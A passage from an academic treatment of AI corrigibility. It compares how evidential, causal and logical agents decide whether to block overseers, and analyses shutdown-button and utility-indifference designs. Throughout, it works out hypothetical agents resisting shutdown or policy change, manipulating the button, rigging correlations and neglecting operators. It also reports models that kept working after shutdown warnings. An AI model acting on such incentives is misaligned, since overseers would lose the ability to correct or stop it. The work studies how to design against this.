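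Some experimental evidence bears on this, but it is hard to interpret. Thorstad describes work by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models kept solving problems after being warned that the next step would shut them down. Researchers at DeepMind then told three leading models that a more capable system would replace them, and the resistance disappeared. One would expect this if the models had weighed what the replacement would achieve. But the resistance also disappeared when the researchers just explained how to comply, so the models may only have needed clearer instructions.

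### When blocking is a symptom

In the original example, now suppose that bad conditions also affect what the agent does, perhaps by disturbing its sensors so that oversight looks more threatening. Agents of this kind block half the time. Conditions are bad with probability 0.8 if they block and 0.2 if they leave things alone. Conditioning on the act gives

Block: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36

Leave alone: 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 11 = 80.6

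The evidential agent leaves the overseers alone, but the causal agent still compares 60 with 54.5 and blocks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, leaving them alone is "auspicious" and blocking is "efficacious". Even a weak correlation between blocking and bad conditions can make the two agents choose differently. If agents block half the time, the evidential agent stops blocking once the probability of bad conditions given blocking exceeds about 0.533. The gain from blocking is so small, compared with the difference between good and bad conditions, that a slightly higher probability of bad conditions outweighs it.

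Gallow uses a helpful notation for the value of one act on the assumption that the agent has chosen another. Applied here, it gives four numbers:

| | Value of blocking | Value of leaving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Given that the agent blocks | 36 | 28.4 |
| Given that the agent leaves things alone | 84 | 80.6 |

Blocking is better in each row, by 7.6 or by 3.4. The evidential agent instead compares 36 in one row with 80.6 in the other, so it credits leaving alone for conditions that leaving alone did not improve. Gallow thinks causal theorists should consider news about how much an act would improve matters but ignore news about how good things were beforehand. The agent should block by that standard too.

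The causal agent's choice is not always this stable. If the new policy were worth 22 in bad conditions, a causal agent certain that it would block would expect 36 from blocking and about 37 from leaving things alone. If it were certain that it would leave things alone, it would expect 84 from blocking and about 82.8 from leaving things alone. Being certain of either choice makes the other look better, as in the story of Death's appointment book. The evidential agent does not have this problem and leaves things alone.

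The evidential reading does not generally favour oversight. If blocking were instead a symptom of good conditions, with the same probabilities, the evidential agent would value blocking at 84 and leaving alone at 28.4, so it would give up as much as 55.6 in utility to block. It can also seek a change that it knows to be harmful. Suppose its only options are to ask for the new policy, which it will then certainly get, or to leave things alone. Half of all agents ask, and conditions are good with probability 0.8 if they ask and 0.2 if they don't. Asking has an evidential value of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66, against 28.4 for leaving alone, so the agent asks. A causal agent values asking at 45 and leaving alone at 54.5, so it does not ask. It seeks a change only when the change or its effects are better by its current utility function.

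An evidential theorist can reasonably ask where these correlations come from. An agent that compares 36 with 80.6 never blocks, so if half of the agents on record did block, at least some of them must have decided in another way, and their record may be a poor guide to this agent. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection to the smoking lesion puzzle, even though their own theory handles it well. They recommend that philosophers abandon the puzzle because nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation between conditions and the overseers' decision is less vulnerable to this objection because it does not involve the agent's choice.

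According to the tickle defence, an evidential agent might also block if it noticed the disturbance in its sensors before deciding. Gallow doubts that agents always have this kind of self-knowledge. An agent may lack access to its own beliefs and desires, or may not know how they lead to its choice, and it may choose without reflecting at all.

The logical agent's choice depends on why blocking and bad conditions are correlated. If a disturbance in the sensors links them, the case is like the smoking lesion, so the logical values are 60 for blocking and 54.5 for not blocking, and the agent blocks. In a second case, many copies of the agent share a network, and bad conditions are largely the result of their blocking. Conditions are bad with probability 0.8 if all the copies block and 0.2 if none do. The logical values are then 36 for blocking and 80.6 for not blocking, so the logical agent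 does not block. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says of the twins' choices that the correlation between them is "not spurious", and the same is true of these copies' choices. If the copies are all causal agents, each blocks because its own restraint would barely affect the network, and they average 36 instead of the 80.6 they would get if none blocked.

### When the overseers simulate the agent

Overseers may also test an agent before they decide what to do with it. Suppose they run an accurate simulation of an agent to see whether it would accept a change it values at −15. They give the real agent a role worth 100 if the simulation accepts and one worth 50 if it resists. The real agent must then accept or resist the change without knowing which role it has.

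An evidential agent compares 100 − 15 = 85 for accepting with 50 for resisting, and accepts. A logical agent makes the same comparison, because the simulation runs the same computation as the agent. A causal agent reasons that the overseers have already assigned the role, so accepting would only lower its payoff by 15. It resists, as the simulation did, and gets the role worth 50. The evidential and logical agents accept as long as the simulation matches the agent's choice more than 65% of the time.

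Before the simulation, the causal agent would have paid up to 35 to bind itself to accept, because its policy could still affect what the simulation does. Everitt, Leike and Hutter find the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. Their causal agent pays $300,000 for a contract that penalises taking both boxes, but only if it can sign before the prediction. A causal agent can thus seek a change to its policy and then resist the same change once the overseers have made their decision.

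The agent might accept even at the later stage if it is unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines this idea for Newcomb's problem. If the agent is the simulation, accepting causes the real agent to get the better role, a gain of 50. If it is the real agent, accepting loses 15. With equal credence in each, accepting is better by 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 15 = 17.5, and it remains better as long as the agent's credence in being the simulation is above 3/13, or about 23%. This assumes that the simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one.

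How much credence the agent should have in being the simulation is controversial. Suppose the overseers run the simulation with probability 0.4 and otherwise toss a coin to assign the role. Judged from the beginning, accepting is worth 70 and resisting 65. Under halfing, the agent keeps its 0.4 probability that there is a simulation and divides it equally between the two copies, so it has credence 0.2 in being the simulation and resists. Under thirding, it divides the expected number of simulated copies, 0.4, by the expected total number of copies, 1.4, so it has credence of about 0.29 and accepts. An earlier result showed that when all the dependence runs through exact copies, the policy that is best from the beginning is compatible with causal decision theory combined with a generalised form of thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to many other kinds of dependence, but they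 also find cases with abrupt dependence where no reasonable theory of such credences always works.

The evidential and logical agents respond differently if they learn their role before responding. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a puzzle of Derek Parfit's with this structure. A driver will rescue an agent from the desert only if she can tell that it will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. An evidential or causal agent would see no reason to pay once in the city, so the driver leaves it behind. A functional agent would pay, so it gets the ride. Similarly, suppose the overseers simulate how the agent would respond on seeing that it has the role worth 100. An evidential or causal agent that sees this role compares 85 with 100 and resists, so the overseers will rarely give it the role. A functional agent still compares 85 with 50 and accepts.

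The functional agent accepts here because it is updateless, not because of the logical supposition itself. MacDermott and colleagues find that in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, updateless evidential and causal agents take one box, while a functional agent that conditions on what it sees takes both.

### Which correlations should count

MacDermott and colleagues point out that earlier work on the incentives of artificial agents assumed causal decision theory, and that agents using other decision theories will face different incentives. The table shows this for the overseers' example and its variants. "Accept" means leaving the overseers' decision alone or complying with it. Where a cell compares two values, the first is for the option the agent chooses.

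| Case | Evidential | Causal | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking says nothing about conditions | Block (60 v. 54.5) | Block (60 v. 54.5) | Block (60 v. 54.5) |
| The same, but the new policy helps in bad conditions | Accept (63.5 v. 60) | Accept (63.5 v. 60) | Accept (63.5 v. 60) |
| Disturbed sensors make blocking a symptom of bad conditions | Accept (80.6 v. 36) | Block (60 v. 54.5) | Block (60 v. 54.5) |
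| Copies that block make conditions bad | Accept (80.6 v. 36) | Block (60 v. 54.5) | Accept (80.6 v. 36) |
| Disturbed sensors make asking for the change a symptom of good conditions | Seek (66 v. 28.4) | Don't seek (54.5 v. 45) | Don't seek (54.5 v. 45) |
| Overseers simulate the agent; role unknown | Accept (85 v. 50) | Resist, saving 15 | Accept (85 v. 50) |
| Overseers simulate the agent; good role already seen | Resist (100 v. 85) | Resist (100 v. 85) | Accept (85 v. 50), if updateless |

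The agents agree about what blocking does but disagree about which other correlations between the change and the world should count. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to how one sets up a decision table, whose states must be independent of the acts. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to the evidential theory, and requiring causal independence leads to the causal one. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the evidential theory preserves too many correlations and the causal theory too few. Their own theory preserves those that arise because something else runs or models the agent's computation. Overseers need to know only how strongly blocking correlates with bad conditions to predict whether an evidential agent will block, but for a causal or logical agent they also need to know why the two are correlated.

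## Compensating an agent for a change with conditional expectations

Designers who do not want to depend on how an agent values a change can try to adjust its rewards so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call one version of this aim a seamless transition. The agent pursues one goal until the change and another afterwards, and beforehand it acts as if it did not expect the change. Such methods require only simple arithmetic on the agent's rewards, which makes them appealing to designers who do not fully understand its goals. But the best-known version uses conditional expectations, which give the agent a reason to manage the news even if its decision theory is causal.

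### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a very simple change, in which programmers press a button that tells the agent to stop. They look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
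4. It has an incentive to build other agents, or successors to itself, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

They knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. Hudson has since described a way of transforming goals that is meant to satisfy the first, second, third and fifth, with an extension for the fourth. Thorstad drops the third requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down.

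The requirements concern what the agent wants because a shutdown routine in its code may not last. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent that can modify itself, and that foresees getting less done once it is off, has a reason to delete the routine. Penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button do not satisfy Soares and colleagues either, because the agent would still have a reason to search for tricks the penalties do not cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

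In the model, the agent takes a first act a, makes an observation that includes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second act. U_N gives the utility of the normal task, and U_S rewards shutting down. Writing a satisfactory U_S is hard (for example, an agent halfway through putting up a building can't safely just stop), but in the model U_S is given.

### Why a plain mixture fails

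The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that shutting down after a press has a fixed utility c. The agent will give up something of value to prevent a press if c is too low, or to cause one if c is too high. Soares and colleagues prove these two claims in their first two theorems.

Let the agent's default act be worth v if nobody presses the button, and let q be the probability that nobody does. A manipulative act, such as deceiving the programmers, costs χ in terms of U_N and raises that probability by δ. The expected utilities are

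Default: q · v + (1 − q) · c

Manipulate: (q + δ) · (v − χ) + (1 − q − δ) · c

Manipulating is better whenever c < v − χ − qχ/δ. If the manipulative act instead lowers q by δ, then by the same algebra manipulating is better whenever c > v − χ + qχ/δ.

With v = 100, q = 0.5, χ = 1 and δ = 0.4, the agent acts to prevent a press if c is below 97.75 and to cause one if c is above 100.25. Between these values it leaves the button alone. If the manipulation cost χ is only 0.01, this safe range narrows to between 99.9775 and 100.0025, and as χ approaches zero only c = v remains safe. Setting c too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, because an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

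A fixed c cannot stay equal to v for long. If an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown wins a lottery, it expects more from its normal task, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. After a heavy loss, it would have a reason to seek shutdown.

One response is to avoid trading off the two utilities. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions in strict order and puts the ordinary task last. The agent pursues the task only among policies that satisfy the safety functions, one of which requires it to leave the probability of a successful shutdown unchanged. The older response keeps both utilities on a single scale and varies the compensation for shutdown with the agent's prospects.

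### The compensation term

Armstrong (2010) introduced this approach in *Utility indifference* with the example of a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator while watching an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up as much as carrying on. Armstrong saw that adding a constant to the utility of every world in which the explosives go off could achieve this without anyone having to understand the AI's goals. The constant does not affect how the AI ranks those worlds against each other.

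Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their button:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

The compensation term f(a) has to make the two cases equally good in expectation, whatever the first act is:

E[U_N | no press; a] = E[U_S + f(a) | press; a]

Since f(a) depends only on the first act, it can come out of the expectation, which gives

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

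The first term adds the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expectation of U_S depends on the agent's second act, which depends on U and therefore on f. This does not make the definition circular, because f(a) is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second act and cannot affect which act is best. After a press, the agent therefore does what is best by U_S, which meets the first requirement.

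To see what it does before a press, write p for the probability of a press given the first act. Then

E[U; a] = (1 − p) · E[U_N | no press; a] + p · ( E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) )

Substituting for f(a) cancels the expectation of U_S and leaves

E[U; a] = (1 − p) · E[U_N | no press; a] + p · E[U_N | no press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

The probability p no longer appears in the expression, so the agent will not give up anything just to make a press more or less likely. It chooses its first act exactly as if it cared only about U_N and were certain that nobody would press the button.

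The agent does not actually hold this belief. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the difference with bets on a coin. Someone who is certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone with accurate beliefs will do the same if their reward is fixed when the coin lands heads, because their bet then affects their reward only if it lands tails.

Another problem is that f(a) is undefined if the act a makes a press certain, because f(a) conditions on "no press", which then has probability zero. The evidential value of a policy is undefined for the same reason if the agent is sure it will not follow that policy. Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that, under certain conditions, this method produces an agent that obeys shutdown instructions. One condition is that a shutdown instruction and its absence both have nonzero probability under every policy.

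### A coin and an arm

An agent with no incentive to change the probability of a button press may still have an incentive to change what a press is correlated with. In an example from Soares and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent learns the result of the toss and the state of the button at the same time. It can just watch, or it can first build a small arm that will press the button if the coin lands tails.

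If the agent watches, whether anyone presses the button has nothing to do with the coin:

E[U_N | no press; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads:

E[U_N | no press; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent therefore builds the arm, and would build it at any cost below 5. It has arranged to be shut down if it has bad luck, which violates the third requirement.

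The overall probability of a press need not change. Suppose the programmers were going to press the button with probability 0.5, for reasons unrelated to the coin, and the agent rewires the button so that it responds only to tails. A press is as likely as before, but the value of the agent's position has risen from 5 to 10.

The second requirement fails too. If an arm already presses the button on heads, then "no press" means tails and the agent's position is worth 0. Removing the arm brings the value back to 5. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after something it regards as very good news has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that the programmers press the button.

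### Infinite improbability drives

The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. In Benja Fallenstein's version, the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Suppose U_N counts dollars, and the ticket costs $1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million. The ticket alone loses 90 cents on average. With the device, the agent values the ticket at $999,999, because the ticket has won in every case where the button isn't pressed. The agent will almost certainly lose and shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a device an "infinite improbability drive", since the agent acts as if it could make very unlikely events happen.

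Compensation is not essential to the problem. Arbital considers a simpler scheme that gives the two cases fixed weights, whatever the real probability of a press:

0.75 · E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | press; a]

This also removes any reason to change the probability of a press for its own sake. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which is terrible by U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then never hits in the cases where the button isn't pressed, which have weight 0.75, so the agent acts as if it had cut the risk from 99% to 25%. As long as the formula conditions on the button, the agent can gain by making the press depend on bad news.

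### Where the evidence comes in

Soares and colleagues say this behaviour resembles evidential decision theory and recall Lewis's complaint about managing the news. They suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix it. The comparison is apt, but readers could take it to mean that the agent itself reasons evidentially, which the agent does not need to do.

In an expression like E[U_N | no press; a], the act stands after a semicolon and the button after a bar. The semicolon marks the probabilities that result from taking the act. Arbital says that, strictly, these should be counterfactuals from acts to outcomes, so on a causal reading the act is set as with the do-operator. The bar marks ordinary conditioning. Building the arm does not influence the coin, and the agent knows this:

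P(heads | do(arm)) = P(heads | do(watch)) = 0.5

P(heads | no press, do(arm)) = 1

The agent uses the first line for its beliefs but still builds the arm, because the second line determines its reward. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent gets U_S plus a compensation term that brings its expected utility up to 10. If the coin lands heads, it also gets 10. Building the arm therefore gets the agent 10 by the utility function its designers gave it. Because the evidential element is in the reward rather than in how the agent chooses, an agent that uses causal decision theory has as much reason to build the arm as one that uses the evidential or the logical theory.

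In the scandal case, an agent pays a researcher $100 million for what amounts to good news. Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, presents this as a way to make evidential agents pay someone to manage the news for them. A causal agent with the same utility function refuses to pay, so replacing the agent's decision theory prevents the payment. That does not help with the arm, where the designers have to change the compensation.

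In the example, the overseers mostly changed the agent's policy in bad conditions, so the agent expected 92 given no change and 17 given a change. A conditional compensation term therefore gives the agent 75 whenever they make the change, but only 11 of that makes up for the change itself. The other 64 makes up for the bad conditions, which the overseers did not cause.

With this payment, leaving the overseers alone is worth 92 to the agent and blocking them is worth 60. The agent accepts oversight, as its designers wanted, but only because these overseers tend to change the policy when conditions are bad. If they instead changed it with probability 0.9 in good conditions and 0.1 in bad ones, the agent would expect only 28 given no change, so leaving them alone would be worth 28. It would then give up as much as 32 in utility to block them, though neither choice depends on what the new policy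 would do.

### What Armstrong's arrows condition on

Armstrong's own version conditions on something else. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that maximises u until it receives a signal to maximise v instead. When the signal comes, its utility function becomes

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

The constant C carries over any payments from earlier switches. When someone sends the signal, a chance event almost always lets it through but very occasionally blocks it permanently. The arrow u→v means that the signal gets through, and u→u means that it is blocked. So E(u | u→u) is the expected value of u if someone sends the signal and it is blocked, not if nobody sends it.

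The same arithmetic applies when only the agent's policy changes. In the overseers' example, suppose that a rare fault sometimes stops the change after they have decided on it. When it does, conditions are still 90% likely to be bad, but the agent keeps its old policy and expects 28. The compensation is then 28 − 17 = 11, which equals the expected loss the change causes. Leaving the overseers alone was worth 54.5 without compensation, and adding 11 in the half of cases where they make the change raises this to 60, the same as blocking. With the other overseers, who act mostly in good conditions, the compensation is 92 − 73 = 19, and leaving them alone is again worth 60.

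The agent also no longer prefers the arm to watching. When the arm presses the button, the coin has already landed tails, and blocking the signal would not turn tails into heads. The agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the arm is worth 5, no more than watching.

This result depends on how one reads u→u. Armstrong treats a blocked signal as roughly equivalent to the agent's utility function never changing, except in some social situations where others respond to what the agent is like. In the coin example the two conditions differ greatly, because with the arm in place the utility function stays the same whenever the coin lands heads, as well as in the rare cases where it lands tails and the signal fails. Conditioning on "no change" before the toss therefore gives almost 10, which brings back the improbability drive.

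The chance event must also be independent of everything the agent can affect. If an agent could make the signal fail only when its lottery ticket wins, it could again collect the value of a winning ticket for a losing one. In 2010, Armstrong had recommended using something like a quantum measurement, partly to keep the event's probability constant and partly so that the agent could never become certain of the result, which would make it divide by zero. He also compared only worlds with the same history up to that event.

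Armstrong proves that the agent maximises u before the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by encouraging or blocking the switch. Designers may not like that such an agent can pass up a gain in u for a larger one it will never collect. Suppose it can raise u by 3 now or by 5 later, but not both, and it knows it will switch to v before the later chance comes. It waits for the 5, but after the switch it no longer cares about u and so doesn't collect it.

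Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the designers want an agent to plan as if no change were coming. A robot hands out wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses 1 if it asks for identification or if a human has to correct its decision, and gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it maximises the sum of these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. The remedy is to add a correction when the robot changes jobs, equal to the most it could still expect under the first reward minus what it expects under the second. The robot then gains nothing from the later sales that extra wristbands would bring, so it gives them only to people who look old enough.

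Soares and colleagues observe that Armstrong's version still leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs and to take bad gambles. Suppose the agent can have the signal sent, and can first bet everything it owns, at ten to one, that the chance event will block the signal. It will almost certainly lose the bet. But the compensation gives the agent what u would be worth if the signal had been blocked, in which case it would have won the bet. So the agent has the signal sent in order to take the bet.

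## Compensating an agent with causal counterfactuals

The agent in the coin example built the arm because its reward depended on how the coin was likely to have landed given that nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might remove this incentive. On the causal reading of their suggestion, the agent asks how well its normal task would go if an intervention kept the button unpressed. It scores its first act a by

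E[U_N | do(no press), do(a)]

An intervention on the button does not affect the coin, so the two acts now get the same score:

Watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Build the arm: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the coin lands tails, the arm still pushes at the button, but the intervention holds the button up, so the agent has to count the tails outcome. The agent gains nothing from the arm and will not pay to build one. Likewise, the lottery ticket is worth −90 cents with or without a device that presses the button when the ticket loses.

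In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) at first claimed that causal counterfactuals also lead to improbability drives. Jessica Taylor, who had studied the causal method in 2016, commented that the evidential version has this problem but the causal version does not. Armstrong agreed that he had misunderstood her and removed the claim.

### Where to intervene

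Using the do-operator only in the compensation term still leaves the agent with an incentive to build the arm. Suppose the agent receives U_N when nobody presses the button. When somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation term that brings its expected total up to E[U_N | do(no press), do(a)], which is 5. If it builds the arm, it gets 10 when the coin lands heads and 5 when it lands tails, for an average of 7.5, compared with 5 for watching. The agent would therefore give up as much as 2.5 in utility to build the arm, because its actual reward for heads still depends on which outcomes go with an unpressed button.

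One solution is to calculate the compensation at the moment of the press, holding fixed everything that has already happened. Armstrong's earlier formula for a switch from u to v then becomes

U = v − E(v | do(v)) + E(u | do(u)) + C

Here do(v) and do(u) edit the world as it stands at that moment to give the agent the utility function v or u, respectively. The arm is again worth 5, as under Armstrong's own formula, but this version does not need the rare chance event he used to block the signal.

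The other solution is to drop the payment and have the agent maximise two interventional expectations directly. Carey and Everitt credit this method to Taylor and call it causal indifference. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest

E[U_N | do(no request), do(π)] + E[U_S | do(request), do(π)]

where the request is the human's instruction to shut down. The agent plans for both cases, but its acts cannot change how much each case counts. In the overseers' example, let the request be an order to change the agent's policy. Whether the agent blocks the order or leaves the overseers alone, it expects 60 on the supposition that no order comes and 45 on the supposition that one does. It has no reason to pay for blocking, even if the overseers mostly order changes in good conditions. Under conditional compensation, that habit would have made the agent give up as much as 32 in utility to block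 them.

The second expectation also gives the agent a reason to stay able to obey. Suppose it can build either a helper that ignores shutdown requests, worth 12 to its normal task, or an obedient helper, worth 10. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button builds the helper that ignores requests. If U_S is −k when anything keeps running after a request and 0 otherwise, a causally indifferent agent compares 12 − k with 10, and builds the obedient helper whenever k is above 2.

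### Other counterfactual designs

Several other designs also use counterfactuals to stop an agent from influencing a choice about its goals, and their names are easy to confuse. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a *policy counterfactual*, which depends on what humans would have chosen if the agent had followed some default policy π₀, such as doing nothing. Let X be the event that the humans choose reward R₁ instead of R₀, and let s be the initial state of the world. After a history h, the agent calculates

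q(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀)

and maximises q(h) · R₁ + (1 − q(h)) · R₀. Its acts cannot affect what would have happened under π₀, so it gains nothing by manipulating the humans. It does want to learn what they would have chosen. But the choice they actually make matters only as evidence about that other choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore do not recommend this design where people need actual control over the agent.

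Their *causal counterfactual* is meant to provide such control. Despite its name, it contains no do-operator. It relies on two rare events that the agent cannot influence: Y₁, in which a quantum event presses the button automatically, and Y₀, in which one stops the button from being pressed. The reward is

P(Y₀ | h) · R₀ + P(Y₁ | h) · R₁

If the agent sees that the button is down, it can rule out Y₀, so only R₁ counts. If the button stays up, it can rule out Y₁, so only R₀ counts. In almost every case the humans decided whether to press the button, so the agent ends up following their decision. It has no motive to influence them, because it cares only about the cases they did not decide.

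*Stratified indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2017, sorts the possible situations by what the humans would have chosen if the agent had taken a default action ∅. The score of an act a is

P(u | ∅) · E_u[ u | a ] + P(v | ∅) · E_v[ v | a ]

The first term covers the situations in which the humans would have chosen utility function u after ∅. In these, a is scored by u even if it makes the humans choose v. The second term does the same with u and v swapped. Armstrong's example is a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, the agent can spend the money to raise the chosen utility function to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. By default the humans are equally likely to choose u or v, whether or not the ticket wins, so the default action scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325.

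The agent could instead make the humans choose u exactly when the ticket wins. This trick would be worth 1 under a scheme that compensates the agent with the value of u given that the humans choose u. Under stratified indifference, it scores only 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, because the winnings now go to u in the situations that belong to v, so the agent leaves the lottery alone.

The drawback is that the agent follows a choice nobody made. Taylor pointed out in the comments that people would hardly ever shut down an AI that did nothing, so P(v | ∅) is close to zero if v is the function that rewards shutdown. She described an agent that tries to find out whether its humans are impatient enough to shut down even an idle machine, and ignores the shutdown signal if they are not. Armstrong confirmed that this matched his model. Such an agent would be most likely to ignore people whose reason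 for stopping it is something it has done.

A fourth design puts two subagents inside one agent. The first maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the second maximises E[U_S | do(press)], each also conditioning on what the agent has observed. If either vetoes an act, the agent takes a default action. The first subagent reasons as if the button will certainly not be pressed, and the second as if it certainly will be, so they should readily agree to give later control to whichever turns out to be right. Until then, any act they approve has to be at least as good as the default for both, which normally rules out building a successor that cannot be shut down. Neither has a reason to tamper with the button, because neither thinks it can change whether the button is pressed.

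This design depends heavily on the default action. If doing nothing is already the best outcome for the shutdown subagent, it will veto everything else, and the agent will never do any work. The designers also have to decide how much each subagent can demand in return for its consent.

### What such agents neglect

All these designs make the agent less sensitive to the real probability of a press, so it may prepare for the wrong things. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention this flaw in their causal counterfactual. If Y₀ and Y₁ are equally likely and the humans are known to want to press the button, the agent will still devote half its efforts to the case in which they try and fail.

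Causal indifference has the same drawback. Suppose that preparing for shutdown lowers utility by 4 if no request comes and raises it by 5 if one does. An agent that gives the two cases equal weight will prepare, even if the real probability of a request is 1% and preparing therefore loses 3.91 on average. The designers can give the shutdown case less weight, but they have to choose that weight in advance or tie it to something the agent can't affect.

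A more serious problem is that the agent may let the button fall into disuse. An intervention on the request cuts every arrow leading into it, including those from the human's judgement, health and information. The agent therefore has no motive to damage any of these to change the request, but it has none to protect them either. If an efficient plan happens to injure the operators, one expectation in the formula is still computed as if the request comes, and the other as if it does not. Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

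The agent cares about what happens after the point of intervention. If designers intervene on the request, the agent has a reason to maintain the wire that carries the request to its off switch, because it would lose U_S if the wire broke. It has no such reason if they intervene on the signal at the end of the wire. So it is safer to intervene as early in the chain as possible, ideally on the human's decision, but a human's decision is harder to define in an agent's model of the world than an electrical signal.

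Agents that condition on "no press" neglect even more, because they plan their first act as if shutdown could not happen. They therefore see no benefit in equipment that works only during shutdown, or in successors that would obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues proved that their designs fail the fourth requirement, which concerns successors. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) starts from this result and proposes a design meant to satisfy all five requirements.

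### Predictors and bets

Causal decision theory has trouble with accurate predictors, and designs based on the do-operator have the same trouble, whichever decision theory the agent follows. Suppose a funder who can predict shutdowns gives the agent's project a grant worth 10 if and only if the funder predicts that nobody will press the shutdown button. The funder predicts this half of the time. Under do(no press), the probability of this prediction is still 50%, so the agent expects 5 from the grant. It then plans for running the project without the money, even though the project always has the grant when nobody presses the button.

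The operators' own decision is an even better predictor of the button. Suppose they decide to press it half the time and the button always works. Someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if the button's state fails to match the operators' decision and costs 50 cents if it matches. Under either intervention the decision and the button are independent, so the bet looks worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25, but the agent loses 50 cents every time.

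A logical version of these designs could also set the button in every simulation of the agent, which would help with overseers who decide by simulating the agent. But it requires an account of which computations count as the same, and it doesn't address causes of the press that involve no simulation, such as the movement of an operator's hand.

Indifference conflicts with sensible betting even when there are no predictors. Suppose an agent values money equally whether or not anyone presses the button, and judges every bet by its real odds. It holds a bet that pays $3 if someone presses the button and costs $1 if no one does. When the probability of a press is 0.5, the bet is worth $1. If the agent can raise that probability to 0.9, the bet becomes worth $2.60, so the agent will pay up to $1.60 to tamper with the button. Such an agent cannot be indifferent to the button once someone has offered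 it a bet like this.

This impossibility applies to evidential, causal and logical agents, because tampering causes the press. Designs avoid it by giving up one of the premises. A causally indifferent agent with equal weights values the bet at $1 whatever it does to the button, but it would take the same bet when the real probability of a press is 0.1, and lose 60 cents on average. An agent with conditional compensation bets as if there will be no press. Designers could also set the weights to the probabilities that would hold if the agent did nothing, as in stratified indifference. The agent would then bet sensibly on whether the button will be pressed, until its ordinary work changed how likely people were to press it.

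### What the theorems cover

Thornley's theorem about agents that reliably prevent or cause a press applies to the plain mixture of U_N and U_S, but not to conditional compensation that makes the two prospects equally good. A causally indifferent agent may well prefer one prospect to the other, but the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for it because it ignores how its acts change their probabilities.

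Thornley has since proposed an agent that compares only histories of the same length, so that it will not give anything up to lengthen its history by avoiding shutdown. Hudson objects that this can make the agent perform worse, and that the agent would treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

Carey and Everitt ask a different question, which is whether the human is better off. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

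- It is obedient, meaning that P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the human's expected utility at zero or above, where zero is a neutral level.

The third condition excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable so that nobody dares to turn it off. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions never leaves the human below the neutral level on average.

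They then compare the two kinds of indifference. Conditional compensation yields a weaker form of obedience, which covers only requests that can occur under the agent's policy, and it requires that the first act always leaves the agent able to obey. Causal indifference yields full obedience as long as some obedient policy exists. It does not need every request to have positive probability, because an intervention can set the request to a value that would never occur naturally. But both results assume that an indifferent agent will keep the human vigilant, which is much of what a designer would want to establish.

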